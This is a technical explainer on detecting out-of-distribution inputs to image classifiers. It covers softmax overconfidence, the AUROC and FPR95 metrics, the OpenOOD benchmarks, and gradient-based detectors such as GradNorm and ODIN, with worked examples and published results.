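# Detecting out-of-distribution inputs with gradients and small perturbations

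## Familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and how a detector is scored

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of recognising that an input to a machine-learning model differs in kind from the model's training data. It is needed because a trained image classifier assigns every image one of the labels it was trained on. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) gives the example of a model that recognises certain types of skin lesion. In a clinic, the model may receive an image of a different skin condition, or of skin with no lesion, and it will still label the image as one of those lesion types. If a detector flags such images, the surrounding system can refer them to a person or withhold the answer.

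Detectors use many signals. One family measures sensitivity, which is how much a network's output or loss would change if its input or weights changed slightly. Some compute derivatives of the network. Others alter the image slightly, run the network again and compare the results.

### What a classifier computes

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplane, bird and truck. Each image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values apiece, so the classifier's input $x$ is a list of 3,072 numbers. Most of the network turns that list into a shorter one, the features $h$, whose length $\lVert h\rVert$ is the feature norm. The last layer computes from $h$ one raw score per class, and these scores $f_1,\dots,f_K$ are the logits. The softmax function then turns them into probabilities:

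$$p_k(x)=\frac{e^{f_k(x)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)/T}}$$

The number $T$ is the temperature, which is normally 1. With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the softmax gives about 94%, 5% and 2%. Raising $T$ to 10 flattens these to 41%, 31% and 28% but keeps the classes in the same order.

The softmax probabilities add up to one over the known classes, so the formula cannot assign any probability to "none of these". A high probability means only that one logit is much larger than the others. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, attribute much of the overconfidence to the exponential, which turns small differences between logits into large differences between probabilities. When they fed random noise to a network trained on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network gave its predicted digit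 an average probability of 91%.

A classifier needs to learn only the features that separate its own classes. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, point out that an airplane may have some of the features that distinguish cats from dogs. A cat-dog classifier can then be sure of its answer even though the airplane looks like neither. They also trained a ResNet-18, a common image network, on the airplanes, cats and trucks of CIFAR-10 and showed it dogs. The dogs' features overlapped heavily with the cats' because the training task had not required the network to tell the two apart.

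In *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) prove that scaling up almost any input eventually makes a ReLU network nearly certain of one class. ReLU units pass positive numbers on and replace negative ones with zero, so the network divides its input space into finitely many regions, and within each region the logits are a linear function plus a constant, $f(x)=Vx+a$. As an input is multiplied by an ever larger number $\alpha$, it eventually stays inside a single region. The gaps between the logits then grow in proportion to $\alpha$, and the probability of one class tends to 1. The proof assumes that no region's matrix $V$ has two identical rows. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not apply directly to images, because pixel values are bounded. They also prove that high confidence far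 from the data depends on the architecture, since radial basis function networks, whose units respond only near stored training points, assign nearly equal probabilities to all classes there.

### New classes and new styles

An in-distribution (familiar) input comes from the distribution that supplied the training data, and an out-of-distribution (OOD, or unfamiliar) input comes from a different one. Taken literally, this definition would make a photograph from a slightly worse camera unfamiliar. Most image benchmarks use a narrower test based on object classes. *In or Out?* (Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein, 2023) gives a strict version, in which an image is OOD if it contains no object of any training class, even in the background.

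The narrower test depends on the distinction between semantic shift, in which classes appear that were absent from training, and covariate shift, in which the classes stay the same but look different. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) counts both style changes and adversarial examples (inputs that an attacker has altered slightly to mislead the network) as covariate shift. *Dissecting Out-of-Distribution Detection and Open-Set Recognition* (2024) illustrates semantic shift with a bicycle shown to a system that never learned bicycles. Its example of covariate shift is night-time, when familiar categories look different and the system may be less accurate.

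A blurry photo of a dog still shows a dog, so *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) counts it as in-distribution. A good classifier should label it, and a good detector should not flag it. *Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) tests this by adding restyled and degraded images of known classes to the in-distribution test images. The motive was a suspicion that many detectors built to find new classes were in practice reacting to changes of style.

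The same worry is the reason for dividing out-of-distribution (OOD) data into near-OOD and far-OOD. According to *COOkeD* (2025), near-OOD data differ from the training data only in their classes, while far-OOD data also differ markedly in appearance. For a CIFAR-10 classifier, a bottle or an apple from CIFAR-100 is near-OOD because both datasets contain small photographs of objects, while a handwritten digit is far-OOD. A northern elephant seal is near-OOD for a classifier trained on ImageNet-1K, the usual large benchmark, whose thousand classes include sea lions but not elephant seals. A detector that succeeds on handwritten digits may still fail on elephant seals, because it could detect the digits by appearance alone.

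Open-set recognition has almost the same aim. According to *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021), researchers usually test it by training a network on some classes of a dataset and holding out the rest as unknowns.

### Scores, thresholds and the softmax baseline

A detector computes a score $S(x)$ for each input and compares it with a threshold $\lambda$. If higher scores mean "more familiar", it accepts $x$ when $S(x)\ge\lambda$ and flags it otherwise. A post-hoc detector does this using an already trained network, without retraining it.

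The simplest post-hoc detector, and the baseline for all the others, is the maximum softmax probability (MSP) of Hendrycks and Gimpel. Its score is the probability of the predicted class:

$$S_{\mathrm{MSP}}(x)=\max_k\, p_k(x)$$

MSP needs no computation beyond the classification itself. The 91% on random noise does not rule it out, because a detector can work with inaccurate probabilities as long as unfamiliar inputs score lower than familiar ones. Hendrycks and Gimpel found that they tend to. However, Li and colleagues observe that MSP measures doubt about which known label fits, not about whether any label fits. An ordinary ImageNet photograph that shows objects of several classes can therefore score low even though it is familiar.

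To judge a detector, researchers collect its scores on familiar and unfamiliar test images. For example, five familiar images might score 0.99, 0.97, 0.93, 0.88 and 0.62, and five unfamiliar ones 0.90, 0.80, 0.71, 0.55 and 0.40.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random familiar image scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, with ties counting half. The curve plots the share of familiar images accepted against the share of unfamiliar images accepted as the threshold moves. The five familiar and five unfamiliar images here form 25 pairs. The top three familiar images each score higher than all five unfamiliar ones, the image at 0.88 scores higher than four, and the image at 0.62 scores higher than two. The familiar image therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 84%, compared with 50% for guessing.

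FPR95 is the share of unfamiliar images that the detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of the familiar ones, so lower is better. With only five familiar images, reaching 95% means accepting all five, so the threshold must drop to 0.62. Three of the five unfamiliar images score above that, which gives an FPR95 of 60%. FPR95 depends heavily on the lowest-scoring familiar images. If the one at 0.62 had scored 0.85 instead, FPR95 would fall from 60% to 20%, while AUROC would rise only from 84% to 92%.

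Published FPR95 figures need some care because papers disagree about which images count as "positive". Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, treat familiar images as positive, as above, and so do Yang, Wang and colleagues (2022) in *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark. Version 1.5 treats unfamiliar images as positive, so its FPR95 is the share of familiar images wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the unfamiliar ones. For the original ten scores, this gives 40% instead of 60%. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues warn that these are different metrics with the same name. AUROC is the same under both definitions.

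The choice of positive class also affects which data the threshold depends on. If familiar images are the positives, the threshold depends only on familiar data, as it could in real use. If unfamiliar images are the positives, the threshold changes with every new test set, but a deployed system needs a single threshold chosen before anyone knows what inputs it will receive. AUROC doesn't require choosing a threshold, so it doesn't measure how wide the gap between the two groups' scores is. A detector can reach 100% AUROC even if its familiar and unfamiliar scores almost touch, but a small error in its threshold would then cause far more misclassifications than it would with a wide gap.

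### Gradients, Jacobians and the data manifold

Let $L$ be a loss, a number that training tries to make small; for classifiers it is usually $-\log p_y(x)$, where $y$ is the correct class. The input gradient $\nabla_x L$ lists the derivative of $L$ with respect to every pixel value. It predicts the effect of a small change $\delta$ to the image:

$$L(x+\delta)\approx L(x)+\nabla_x L\cdot\delta$$

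The parameter gradient holds the image still and asks how the loss would respond to a change in the network's weights $\theta_1,\dots,\theta_P$:

$$\nabla_\theta L=\left(\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_1},\dots,\frac{\partial L}{\partial\theta_P}\right)$$

Training uses this same quantity to update the weights, but a detector computes it for one test image without changing them. The image has no label, so the detector's designer must choose what to use in place of the correct class, such as the predicted class or equal probability for every class.

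A gradient describes one output. The Jacobian collects the derivatives of several outputs at once, such as all the logits:

$$J_{ki}=\frac{\partial f_k}{\partial x_i}$$

For a CIFAR-10 classifier, this is a table with 10 rows and 3,072 columns. In a ReLU network, it equals the matrix $V$ of the region containing the image.

The data manifold is an assumption about where real data are found. Almost every random setting of 3,072 pixel values looks like static, whereas a handwritten 7 can lean, thicken or shift and remain a 7. This suggests that real images lie near a surface with far fewer directions of movement than there are pixel values:

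$$\mathcal{M}=\{\,g(z): z\in\mathbb{R}^d\,\},\qquad d\ll D$$

Here $D$ is the number of pixel values, $z$ is a short list of settings, and $g$ is a function that turns the settings into an image. If handwritten digits formed such a manifold, an image of uniformly random pixels would lie on it with probability zero, as Hein and colleagues note. Nobody knows $g$ for natural photographs, so a method that relies on the manifold has to learn an approximation of it.

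### The OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark

Papers on OOD detection long used different test sets, which made their figures hard to compare. OpenOOD fixes the pairings, and recent work such as *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses its suites. In version 1.5 the pairings are these:

| Familiar data | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
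| CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10, Tiny ImageNet | MNIST, SVHN, Textures, Places365 |
| ImageNet-200 and ImageNet-1K | SSB-hard, NINCO | iNaturalist, Textures, OpenImage-O |

SVHN contains images of house numbers, Textures of surface patterns, and Places365 of scenes. ImageNet-200 is a 200-class subset of ImageNet-1K that takes less compute to use. SSB-hard has 49,000 images from 980 categories of the larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO has 5,879 images that Bitterwolf and colleagues checked one by one for known objects.

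"Near" and "far" have somewhat different meanings in the CIFAR and ImageNet rows. For CIFAR, Zhang and colleagues sorted the datasets by content. ImageNet's thousand classes are too varied for that, so they labeled a dataset near if existing detectors did poorly on it. Near-OOD images are therefore harder to detect on ImageNet partly because of how they were chosen.

Some of the supposedly unfamiliar images contain familiar objects. Bitterwolf and colleagues inspected 400 random images from each of several test sets. Excluding unclear cases, they found an ImageNet-1K class in 41.6% of the images from SSB-hard, 25.6% from Textures, 4.9% from OpenImage-O and 2.5% from the iNaturalist plants. For example, Textures images labelled "striped" often show a zebra. If a detector correctly accepts such an image as familiar, that counts as an error. If the contaminated images in SSB-hard scored like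 familiar ones, even a perfect detector would reach an AUROC of only about 79% there (0.584 + 0.416/2).

Version 1.5 also keeps validation data separate from test data. Many detectors have adjustable settings, such as a temperature or the size of a change to the image. Several earlier papers, including Liang and colleagues', chose these settings using the same unfamiliar images on which they reported results, and Zhang and colleagues object that this makes the results too optimistic. They therefore tune on a separate set of unfamiliar images that shares no classes with the test images: 1,000 pictures from 20 Tiny ImageNet classes for the CIFAR benchmarks, and 1,763 pictures from OpenImage-O for ImageNet. These pictures still come from the same collections as some of the test images, so tuning uses more information about the test data than would be available in real use.

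## Four derivatives that are all called sensitivity

*Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Jaziri, Rogmann and colleagues, 2026) states that unfamiliar inputs often induce larger gradients than familiar ones, while *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (Huang, Geng and Li, 2021) reports smaller ones. Both can be right because they refer to different derivatives. Authors use "gradient" and "sensitivity" for at least four quantities: the Jacobian of the class probabilities with respect to the input, the input gradient of the log-confidence, the parameter gradient of a loss, and the second derivatives of a loss.

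Two made-up images help to tell these apart. Suppose a three-class network gives a familiar image A the logits (8, 0, 0) and an unfamiliar image B the logits (2, 1, 0). At temperature 1, the softmax gives a top probability of 99.93% for A and 66.5% for B. The top probability is higher for the familiar image, as one would hope, but this isn't guaranteed.

### The Jacobian of the class probabilities

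The Jacobian $J$ of the previous section contains the derivatives of the logits. Many authors differentiate the probabilities instead, which brings in the softmax:

$$\frac{\partial p_k}{\partial x_i}=p_k\Big(J_{ki}-\sum_j p_j\,J_{ji}\Big)$$

The usual one-number summary is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. In *Sensitivity and Generalization in Neural Networks*, Novak, Bahri and colleagues (2018) relate this norm to the effect of input noise. When independent Gaussian noise of small variance $\epsilon$ is added to every pixel, the expected squared change in the probabilities is about $\epsilon$ times the squared norm.

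The formula combines how strongly the logits respond to the pixels with how strongly the probabilities respond to the logits. The second depends only on the probabilities. The derivative of a probability with respect to its own logit is $p_k(1-p_k)$. For the top class, this is about 0.0007 for A and 0.22 for B, so the same small change in the top logit changes B's top probability about 330 times as much as A's.

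This is softmax saturation: when the network is nearly certain, the softmax is almost flat, so the probabilities hardly move even if the logits do. A small probability Jacobian may mean that the network's logits are stable around the image, or only that the network is confident. If an unfamiliar image received the logits (8, 0, 0), its softmax factor would be as small as A's. Saturation therefore makes confident answers on unfamiliar images look stable, although these are the errors a detector has to catch.

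### The input gradient of the log-confidence

Let $\hat y$ be the predicted class. The log-confidence is the logarithm of that class's probability, and its input gradient at temperature $T$ is

$$\nabla_x\log p_{\hat y}(x;T)=\frac{1}{T}\Big(\nabla_x f_{\hat y}-\sum_k p_k(x;T)\,\nabla_x f_k\Big)$$

Taking the logarithm removes the factor $p_{\hat y}$ in front of the bracket, but at $T=1$ the bracket itself still vanishes as the network becomes certain. To see how much of this comes from the softmax, one can differentiate with respect to the logits and leave the pixels out. The L1 norm of that gradient, meaning the sum of its absolute values, is $2(1-p_{\hat y})/T$:

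| Temperature | A: logits (8, 0, 0) | B: logits (2, 1, 0) | B divided by A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0013 | 0.67 | about 500 |
| 10 | 0.095 | 0.127 | 1.3 |
| 1000 | 0.001330 | 0.001333 | 1.002 |

At temperature 1 the unfamiliar image has a much larger gradient than the familiar one, but at temperature 1000 the two gradients are almost equal. This is because a high temperature pushes every probability towards $1/K$, where $K$ is the number of classes. The bracket then becomes the slope of the predicted class's logit minus the average slope of all the logits. The softmax is no longer saturated, so any remaining difference between a familiar and an unfamiliar image comes almost entirely from the network's Jacobian.

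A's norm is about 0.0013 at both ends of the table, for different reasons. At $T=1$ the bracket is nearly zero. At $T=1000$ the bracket is of ordinary size, but the factor $1/T$ makes the norm small. This factor does not affect the step in ODIN, the detector introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, because ODIN chooses its step using only the sign of each pixel's derivative. The paper tries temperatures from 1 to 1000 and reports that familiar images respond more strongly to such a step. This finding does not conflict with B's larger gradient at $T=1$.

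### The parameter gradient of a loss

The parameter gradient depends on the target that stands in for the missing label. Write this target as a probability distribution $q$ over the classes, and let $L_q=-\sum_k q_k\log p_k$. Then

$$\nabla_\theta L_q=\sum_k (p_k-q_k)\,\nabla_\theta f_k$$

The target enters only through the differences $p_k-q_k$, but changing it can reverse which image has the larger value for the same network. With the predicted class as the target, $q=(1,0,0)$, the sum of the absolute differences measures how far the prediction is from certainty, and it is 0.0013 for A and 0.67 for B. With a uniform target, $q=(\tfrac13,\tfrac13,\tfrac13)$, the sum measures how far the prediction is from uniform, and it is 1.33 for A and 0.66 for B.

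These are only the softmax's part of the gradient, since the formula also multiplies each difference by the logit's derivative with respect to the weights. But the reversal also occurs in real networks. Huang and colleagues built their detector, GradNorm, on the uniform target because familiar images then had larger gradients than unfamiliar ones. When they used the predicted class as the target instead, unfamiliar images had the larger gradients.

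*Leveraging Gradients for Unsupervised Accuracy Estimation under Distribution Shift* (Xie, Odonnat and colleagues, 2024) uses a related method, based partly on predicted classes, to estimate a classifier's accuracy on a new, unlabelled dataset. The method labels each image with the predicted class if the network's confidence exceeds a threshold, and with a randomly drawn class otherwise. It then averages the last-layer gradients over the dataset and takes the norm of the average. The norm tends to be larger where the network is less accurate, and the paper reports better estimates than eight competing methods across 11 benchmarks.

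A random label affects the gradient differently from a uniform target. For B, the absolute differences add up to 0.67 if the label is the predicted class, but to 1.51 or 1.82 if it is one of the other two. A wrong label therefore enlarges the gradient of an uncertain image, whereas a uniform target shrinks it relative to that of a confident one. This is why a large norm can be a bad sign in the score of Xie and colleagues but a good sign in GradNorm. Their score also describes a whole dataset, so it cannot be used to decide whether to accept a single image.

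### Second derivatives of the loss

First derivatives describe slope. Second derivatives describe curvature, meaning how the slope itself changes. The Hessian collects them, either for the pixels or for the weights:

$$H^{(x)}_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial x_i\,\partial x_j},\qquad H^{(\theta)}_{ij}=\frac{\partial^2 L}{\partial\theta_i\,\partial\theta_j}$$

A small change $\delta$ to the image adds $\tfrac12\,\delta^{\top}H^{(x)}\delta$ to the linear prediction of the previous section.

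Differentiating the loss twice with respect to the logits gives the matrix $\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}$, whatever the target. Its entry for the top logit is $p_{\hat y}(1-p_{\hat y})$, so A and B again get 0.0007 and 0.22. Inside one linear region of a ReLU network, where the logits are $Vx+a$, the pixel Hessian is exactly

$$H^{(x)}=V^{\top}\big(\mathrm{diag}(p)-pp^{\top}\big)V$$

A confident prediction therefore reduces the curvature of the loss as well as the slope of the probabilities. The weight Hessian has a corresponding term and a second term, $\sum_k(p_k-q_k)\nabla^2_\theta f_k$, so the choice of target matters again.

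An image can also have zero slope but nonzero curvature. With logits (0, 0, 0), the gradient under the uniform target is zero because the probabilities already match the target. The second derivative with respect to any one logit is still 0.22, about the same as for B's top logit. A result about Hessians, whether with respect to the pixels or the weights, therefore does not establish how the gradients behave.

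### Jacobian norms near and away from training data

In 2018 Novak and colleagues measured how the probability Jacobian changes as an input approaches the training data. They trained a fully connected ReLU network, with 20 layers of 200 units, on MNIST digits. They repeated the training 128 times and averaged the measurements. For each network they followed three kinds of ellipse through the space of images:

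- an ellipse through three training digits of different classes;
- an ellipse through three training digits of the same class;
- a random ellipse, which almost certainly passes nowhere near a real digit but whose points have about the same average length, as vectors, as the training images.

The Jacobian norm stayed roughly constant along the random ellipses. Along the ellipses through digits, it fell sharply near each training digit and rose again in between, rising further between digits of different classes than between those of the same class. This fits the idea of a data manifold, since a blend of two 7s is more likely to resemble a digit than a blend of a 7 and a 2 is. Novak and colleagues caution that this need not hold for more complex datasets.

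Saturation could produce part of this fall, because the networks classified every training digit correctly and training with the usual loss pushes the probabilities of such digits towards 1. But Novak and colleagues also counted how often each path crossed from one linear region to another, by recording which ReLU units were on. Crossings were also rarer near the training digits. The count doesn't depend on the softmax, so the network's inner layers did behave more simply there. However, it doesn't measure how steep the logits are within a region, which a detector based on $J$ would need.

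The experiment also differs from OOD detection. Its familiar points are training images, whereas a detector would receive new images of the same classes. Its unfamiliar points are blends and random patterns, so the results provide little evidence about near-OOD inputs such as photographs of an animal outside the training classes.

Novak and colleagues found a less consistent pattern when they looked at individual test images. The images with the highest Jacobian norms were mostly misclassified, but some other misclassified images had norms many orders of magnitude smaller than those of correctly classified ones. They explain this by showing that if the logits are about equally steep for all classes and inputs, the norm of the correct class's row of the Jacobian is roughly proportional to $p_y(1-p_y)$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the correct class. That product is about 0.001 whether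 $p_y$ is 0.999 or 0.001, so a confident mistake can have as small a norm as a confident correct prediction.

If the logits were equally steep everywhere, as assumed above, the probability Jacobian would be little more than a complicated function of the probabilities, which MSP already uses without computing any derivative. The Jacobian can therefore add information for detection only to the extent that the steepness of the logits differs between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

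Later work made the problem with the softmax more visible. Forouzesh, Salehi and Thiran (2020), in *Generalization Comparison of Deep Neural Networks via Output Sensitivity*, compared convolutional networks of four types (VGG13, VGG16, ResNet18 and ResNet34) trained on CIFAR-10. They asked how well different sensitivity measures correlate with a network's test loss:

| Measure | After the softmax | Before the softmax |
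|---|---|---|
| Jacobian norm | 0.116 | 0.414 |
| Variance of the output change under random input noise | 0.381 | 0.648 |

Both measures did better on the logits than on the softmax outputs. Forouzesh and colleagues give the same reason as above, that a network that confidently picks a wrong class has a tiny softmax derivative, so its Jacobian wrongly suggests that it generalizes well. The noise measure was more than ten times faster to compute because it needs no derivatives.

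Novak and colleagues had found instead that the logit Jacobian was less predictive than the probability Jacobian. The results may differ because the studies used different networks and measures. Novak and colleagues mostly compared fully connected networks that fitted their training data perfectly, and judged them by the gap between training and test accuracy. Forouzesh and colleagues used test loss, which heavily penalizes confident mistakes, the kind the probability Jacobian misses. Both studies rank whole networks on familiar data rather than testing whether a Jacobian norm separates familiar from unfamiliar images within one network, so the correlations in the table are not a substitute for an AUROC.

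### GradNorm described as an input gradient

Since the four quantities share a vocabulary, they are easy to swap by accident. In the background appendix of their paper on diffusion models, Jaziri and colleagues define GradNorm as

$$o(x)=\lVert\nabla_x\,\ell(\hat y\mid x)\rVert_2$$

where $\ell$ is the loss. They add that a larger value signals a greater chance that the input is OOD, and they cite Huang and colleagues for this. But the score that Huang and colleagues propose differentiates with respect to the network's weights, uses a uniform target, takes the L1 norm by default, and is larger for familiar inputs. The survey by Salehi and colleagues has the variable and the direction right.

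The formula in the appendix, the log-confidence gradient at $T=1$, is itself a reasonable detector. By the softmax factors alone, it would flag B, as GradNorm would. But if someone combines the definition of one with the direction of the other, the scores rank A as the unfamiliar image, and an AUROC of 84% becomes 16%. Jaziri and colleagues do not include GradNorm in their comparison, so the slip does not affect their results.

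Gu, Qiao and Li (2025), in *Gradient Short-Circuit*, summarize GradNorm as the gradient norm of the log softmax, without specifying the variable or the target. Their own method uses a different derivative, that of the predicted class's logit with respect to the network's internal features. Softmax saturation cannot affect this derivative because the logit comes before the softmax. In a two-dimensional plot of these gradients from a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10, the gradients for SVHN house numbers looked large and scattered, while those for CIFAR-10 images looked more uniform.

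It matters which layer's features Gu and colleagues use for the gradient. The derivative of a class's logit with respect to $h$, the vector that enters the last layer, is that class's row of weights, which is the same for every image. Two images with the same predicted class can have different gradients only if Gu and colleagues take the gradients at an earlier layer, with nonlinear units between that layer and the logits.

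## ODIN: raising the network's confidence before reading it

ODIN (Out-of-DIstribution detector for Neural networks) is a post-hoc detector from 2017. Huang and colleagues credit it as the first method to use gradients for OOD detection. Like MSP, it scores an image by the probability of the predicted class, but it first alters the image slightly to make the network more confident, and it divides the logits by a large temperature.

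### The algorithm

The user fixes a temperature $T$, a step size $\varepsilon$ and a threshold $\delta$ in advance. For each test image $x$, ODIN then does the following:

1. Run the network on $x$, find the predicted class $\hat y$, and compute its probability at temperature $T$.
2. Compute the input gradient of the log-confidence, $\nabla_x\log p_{\hat y}(x;T)$, and keep only the sign of each pixel value's derivative.
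3. Move every pixel value by $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises the confidence:

$$\tilde x=x+\varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\log p_{\hat y}(x;T)\big)$$

4. Run the network on $\tilde x$ and take the largest probability as the score, $S_{\mathrm{ODIN}}(x)=\max_k p_k(\tilde x;T)$.
5. Accept the image as familiar if the score is above $\delta$, and flag it otherwise.

This perturbation raises the log-confidence more than any other that changes each pixel value by at most $\varepsilon$, as far as the linear approximation holds. The idea comes from adversarial attacks, which take a similar step in the opposite direction to lower the network's confidence in the correct class. Those attacks need the correct label, but ODIN needs only the network's own prediction.

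If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a typical step size $\varepsilon$ of 0.0014 is about a third of the smallest brightness difference that an ordinary image file can store. The system uses the altered image only for detection and still classifies the original. The procedure takes two forward passes and one backward pass, according to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.detector.odin*, while MSP takes one forward pass.

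Raising every image's score equally would leave the ranking unchanged, so ODIN's step helps only if it raises the scores of familiar images more than those of unfamiliar ones. The next section covers this difference.

### Why a high temperature can help

At $T=1000$, the two made-up images of the previous section, with logits (8, 0, 0) and (2, 1, 0), get top probabilities of 0.3351 and 0.3337, both barely above one third. Such close scores can still be useful because a detector needs only their order, and temperature can change that order.

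To show how, *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* expands the softmax for large $T$. Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{f_{\hat y}/T}$ leaves only the gaps between the top logit and each logit:

$$p_{\hat y}(x;T)=\frac{1}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{-(f_{\hat y}-f_i)/T}}$$

When $T$ is large, each exponent is small, and $e^{-a}\approx 1-a+a^2/2$. Substituting this gives

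$$p_{\hat y}(x;T)\approx\frac{1}{K-\frac{K-1}{T}\left(U_1-\frac{U_2}{2T}\right)}$$

with

$$U_1=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\ne\hat y}(f_{\hat y}-f_i),\qquad U_2=\frac{1}{K-1}\sum_{i\ne\hat y}(f_{\hat y}-f_i)^2$$

$U_1$ is the average gap between the top logit and the others. $U_2$ is the average squared gap, which equals $U_1^2$ plus the variance of the gaps. The score rises with $U_1$ and falls with $U_2$.

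Liang and colleagues measured $U_1$ and $U_2$ on a DenseNet, a convolutional network with many connections between layers, trained on CIFAR-10. Familiar images tended to have a larger $U_1$, which helps detection. But among images with similar $U_1$, the familiar ones had a larger $U_2$, which hurts it. In the paper's example, a photograph of a dog had a logit for "dog" that was close to its logit for "cat" and far from the one for "truck", so the gaps varied a lot. An unfamiliar image from Tiny ImageNet had one large logit and the rest bunched together.

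The same pattern is easy to reproduce with invented logits. Suppose a network that knows dogs, cats and trucks gives a dog the logits (12, 10, 0) and an unfamiliar image the logits (6, 0, 0). The dog has the larger average gap (7 against 6), but its gaps are uneven:

| Temperature | Score of the dog | Score of the unfamiliar image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.995 |
| 10 | 0.472 | 0.477 |
| 100 | 0.3488 | 0.3468 |
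| 1000 | 0.33489 | 0.33467 |

At temperature 1, the network splits its probability between dog and cat, so MSP ranks the dog as the less familiar image. At temperature 100, it correctly ranks the dog as the more familiar one. The term $U_2/2T$ is then only 0.37 for the dog, compared with a $U_1$ of 7. Raising the temperature to 1000 removes most of the remaining $U_2/2T$ term without changing the order.

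This is why raising $T$ above about 100 made little further difference in the original experiments. Liang and colleagues prove that, without the input step, the detection error approaches a constant as $T$ grows, and that this constant depends on the logits only through $U_1$. Since $U_1$ is proportional to the top logit minus the average of all the logits, ODIN with a very high temperature and no input step ranks images by that difference, and its score uses no derivatives.

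The argument assumes that familiar images have more uneven gaps, which isn't guaranteed for other data. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical-imaging benchmarks, tried temperatures of 1, 10, 100 and 1000 when tuning ODIN. Of the four settings selected, two used a temperature of 1 and two used 10.

### The original results

Liang and colleagues trained two main networks, a 100-layer DenseNet and the Wide ResNet WRN-28-10, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100. The unfamiliar images came from Tiny ImageNet, from two collections of scenes called LSUN and iSUN, and from random noise. To match the 32 × 32 input size, they either cut a patch out of each Tiny ImageNet or LSUN picture or shrank the whole picture. The entries below give FPR95 in percent, first for MSP and then for ODIN:

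| Unfamiliar images | DenseNet, CIFAR-10 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-10 | DenseNet, CIFAR-100 | WRN-28-10, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 34.7 → 4.3 | 38.9 → 23.4 | 67.8 → 17.3 | 66.6 → 43.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet, shrunk | 40.8 → 7.5 | 45.6 → 25.5 | 82.2 → 44.3 | 79.2 → 55.9 |
| LSUN, cropped | 39.3 → 8.7 | 35.0 → 21.8 | 69.4 → 17.6 | 74.0 → 39.6 |
| LSUN, shrunk | 33.6 → 3.8 | 35.0 → 17.6 | 83.3 → 44.0 | 82.2 → 56.5 |
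| iSUN | 37.2 → 6.3 | 40.6 → 21.3 | 84.8 → 49.5 | 82.7 → 57.3 |
| Gaussian noise | 12.3 → 0.0 | 0.3 → 0.0 | 95.4 → 0.2 | 99.2 → 1.0 |

ODIN beat MSP on FPR95 in every row. The improvement was much smaller on the Wide ResNet, even though that network was the more accurate classifier. On CIFAR-10 against cropped Tiny ImageNet, the Wide ResNet's AUROC rose only from 92.9% to 94.2%.

Temperature and step each helped alone, and combining them worked better overall. Too large a step made detection worse. Some of the gains in the table needed no step. For cropped LSUN, the best $\varepsilon$ for all the CIFAR-10 networks was zero, so temperature alone accounts for the DenseNet's fall from 39.3% to 8.7%. A separate experiment on MNIST digits also used no step.

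These figures are now mostly of historical interest. Zhang and colleagues left the shrunk versions of LSUN and Tiny ImageNet out of OpenOOD because obvious artifacts in the images make detection trivial. The scenes and the noise in the table are also far-OOD. OpenOOD counts Tiny ImageNet as near-OOD, but the cropped version shows only patches of its pictures, which Liang and colleagues found to be statistically much further from CIFAR-100 than the shrunk pictures. When they held out 20 classes of CIFAR-100 as the unfamiliar images, ODIN improved on MSP by only a few points. The section on benchmark results returns to this test.

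### Does it matter which images set the step size?

For each unfamiliar dataset, Liang and colleagues set aside 1,000 images and used them to choose among ten temperatures from 1 to 1000 and 21 step sizes from 0 to 0.004. They kept the pair with the lowest FPR95 and tested it on the remaining images of the same dataset.

According to the ODIN paper, the choice of tuning images "appears to be unimportant". In the test of this claim, ODIN was tuned on one dataset and its FPR95 was measured on the others. For the DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, six of the seven tuning sets led to identical results. Tuning on cropped LSUN, however, roughly doubled FPR95 on several other sets, for example from 7.5% to 14.9% on shrunk Tiny ImageNet. That was still far below MSP's 40.7%. But the tuning sets were all scenes, objects from other collections or noise, so the experiment could not show whether the settings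 carry over to a different kind of unfamiliar image.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, ran a harsher test by tuning ODIN on adversarial images made from the familiar data, as someone with no unfamiliar images might do. For a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10, FPR95 on LSUN rose only from 3.8% to 7.1%. For a ResNet trained on CIFAR-100 and tested on house numbers, it rose from 37.3% to 87.8%, worse than MSP's 79.7%.

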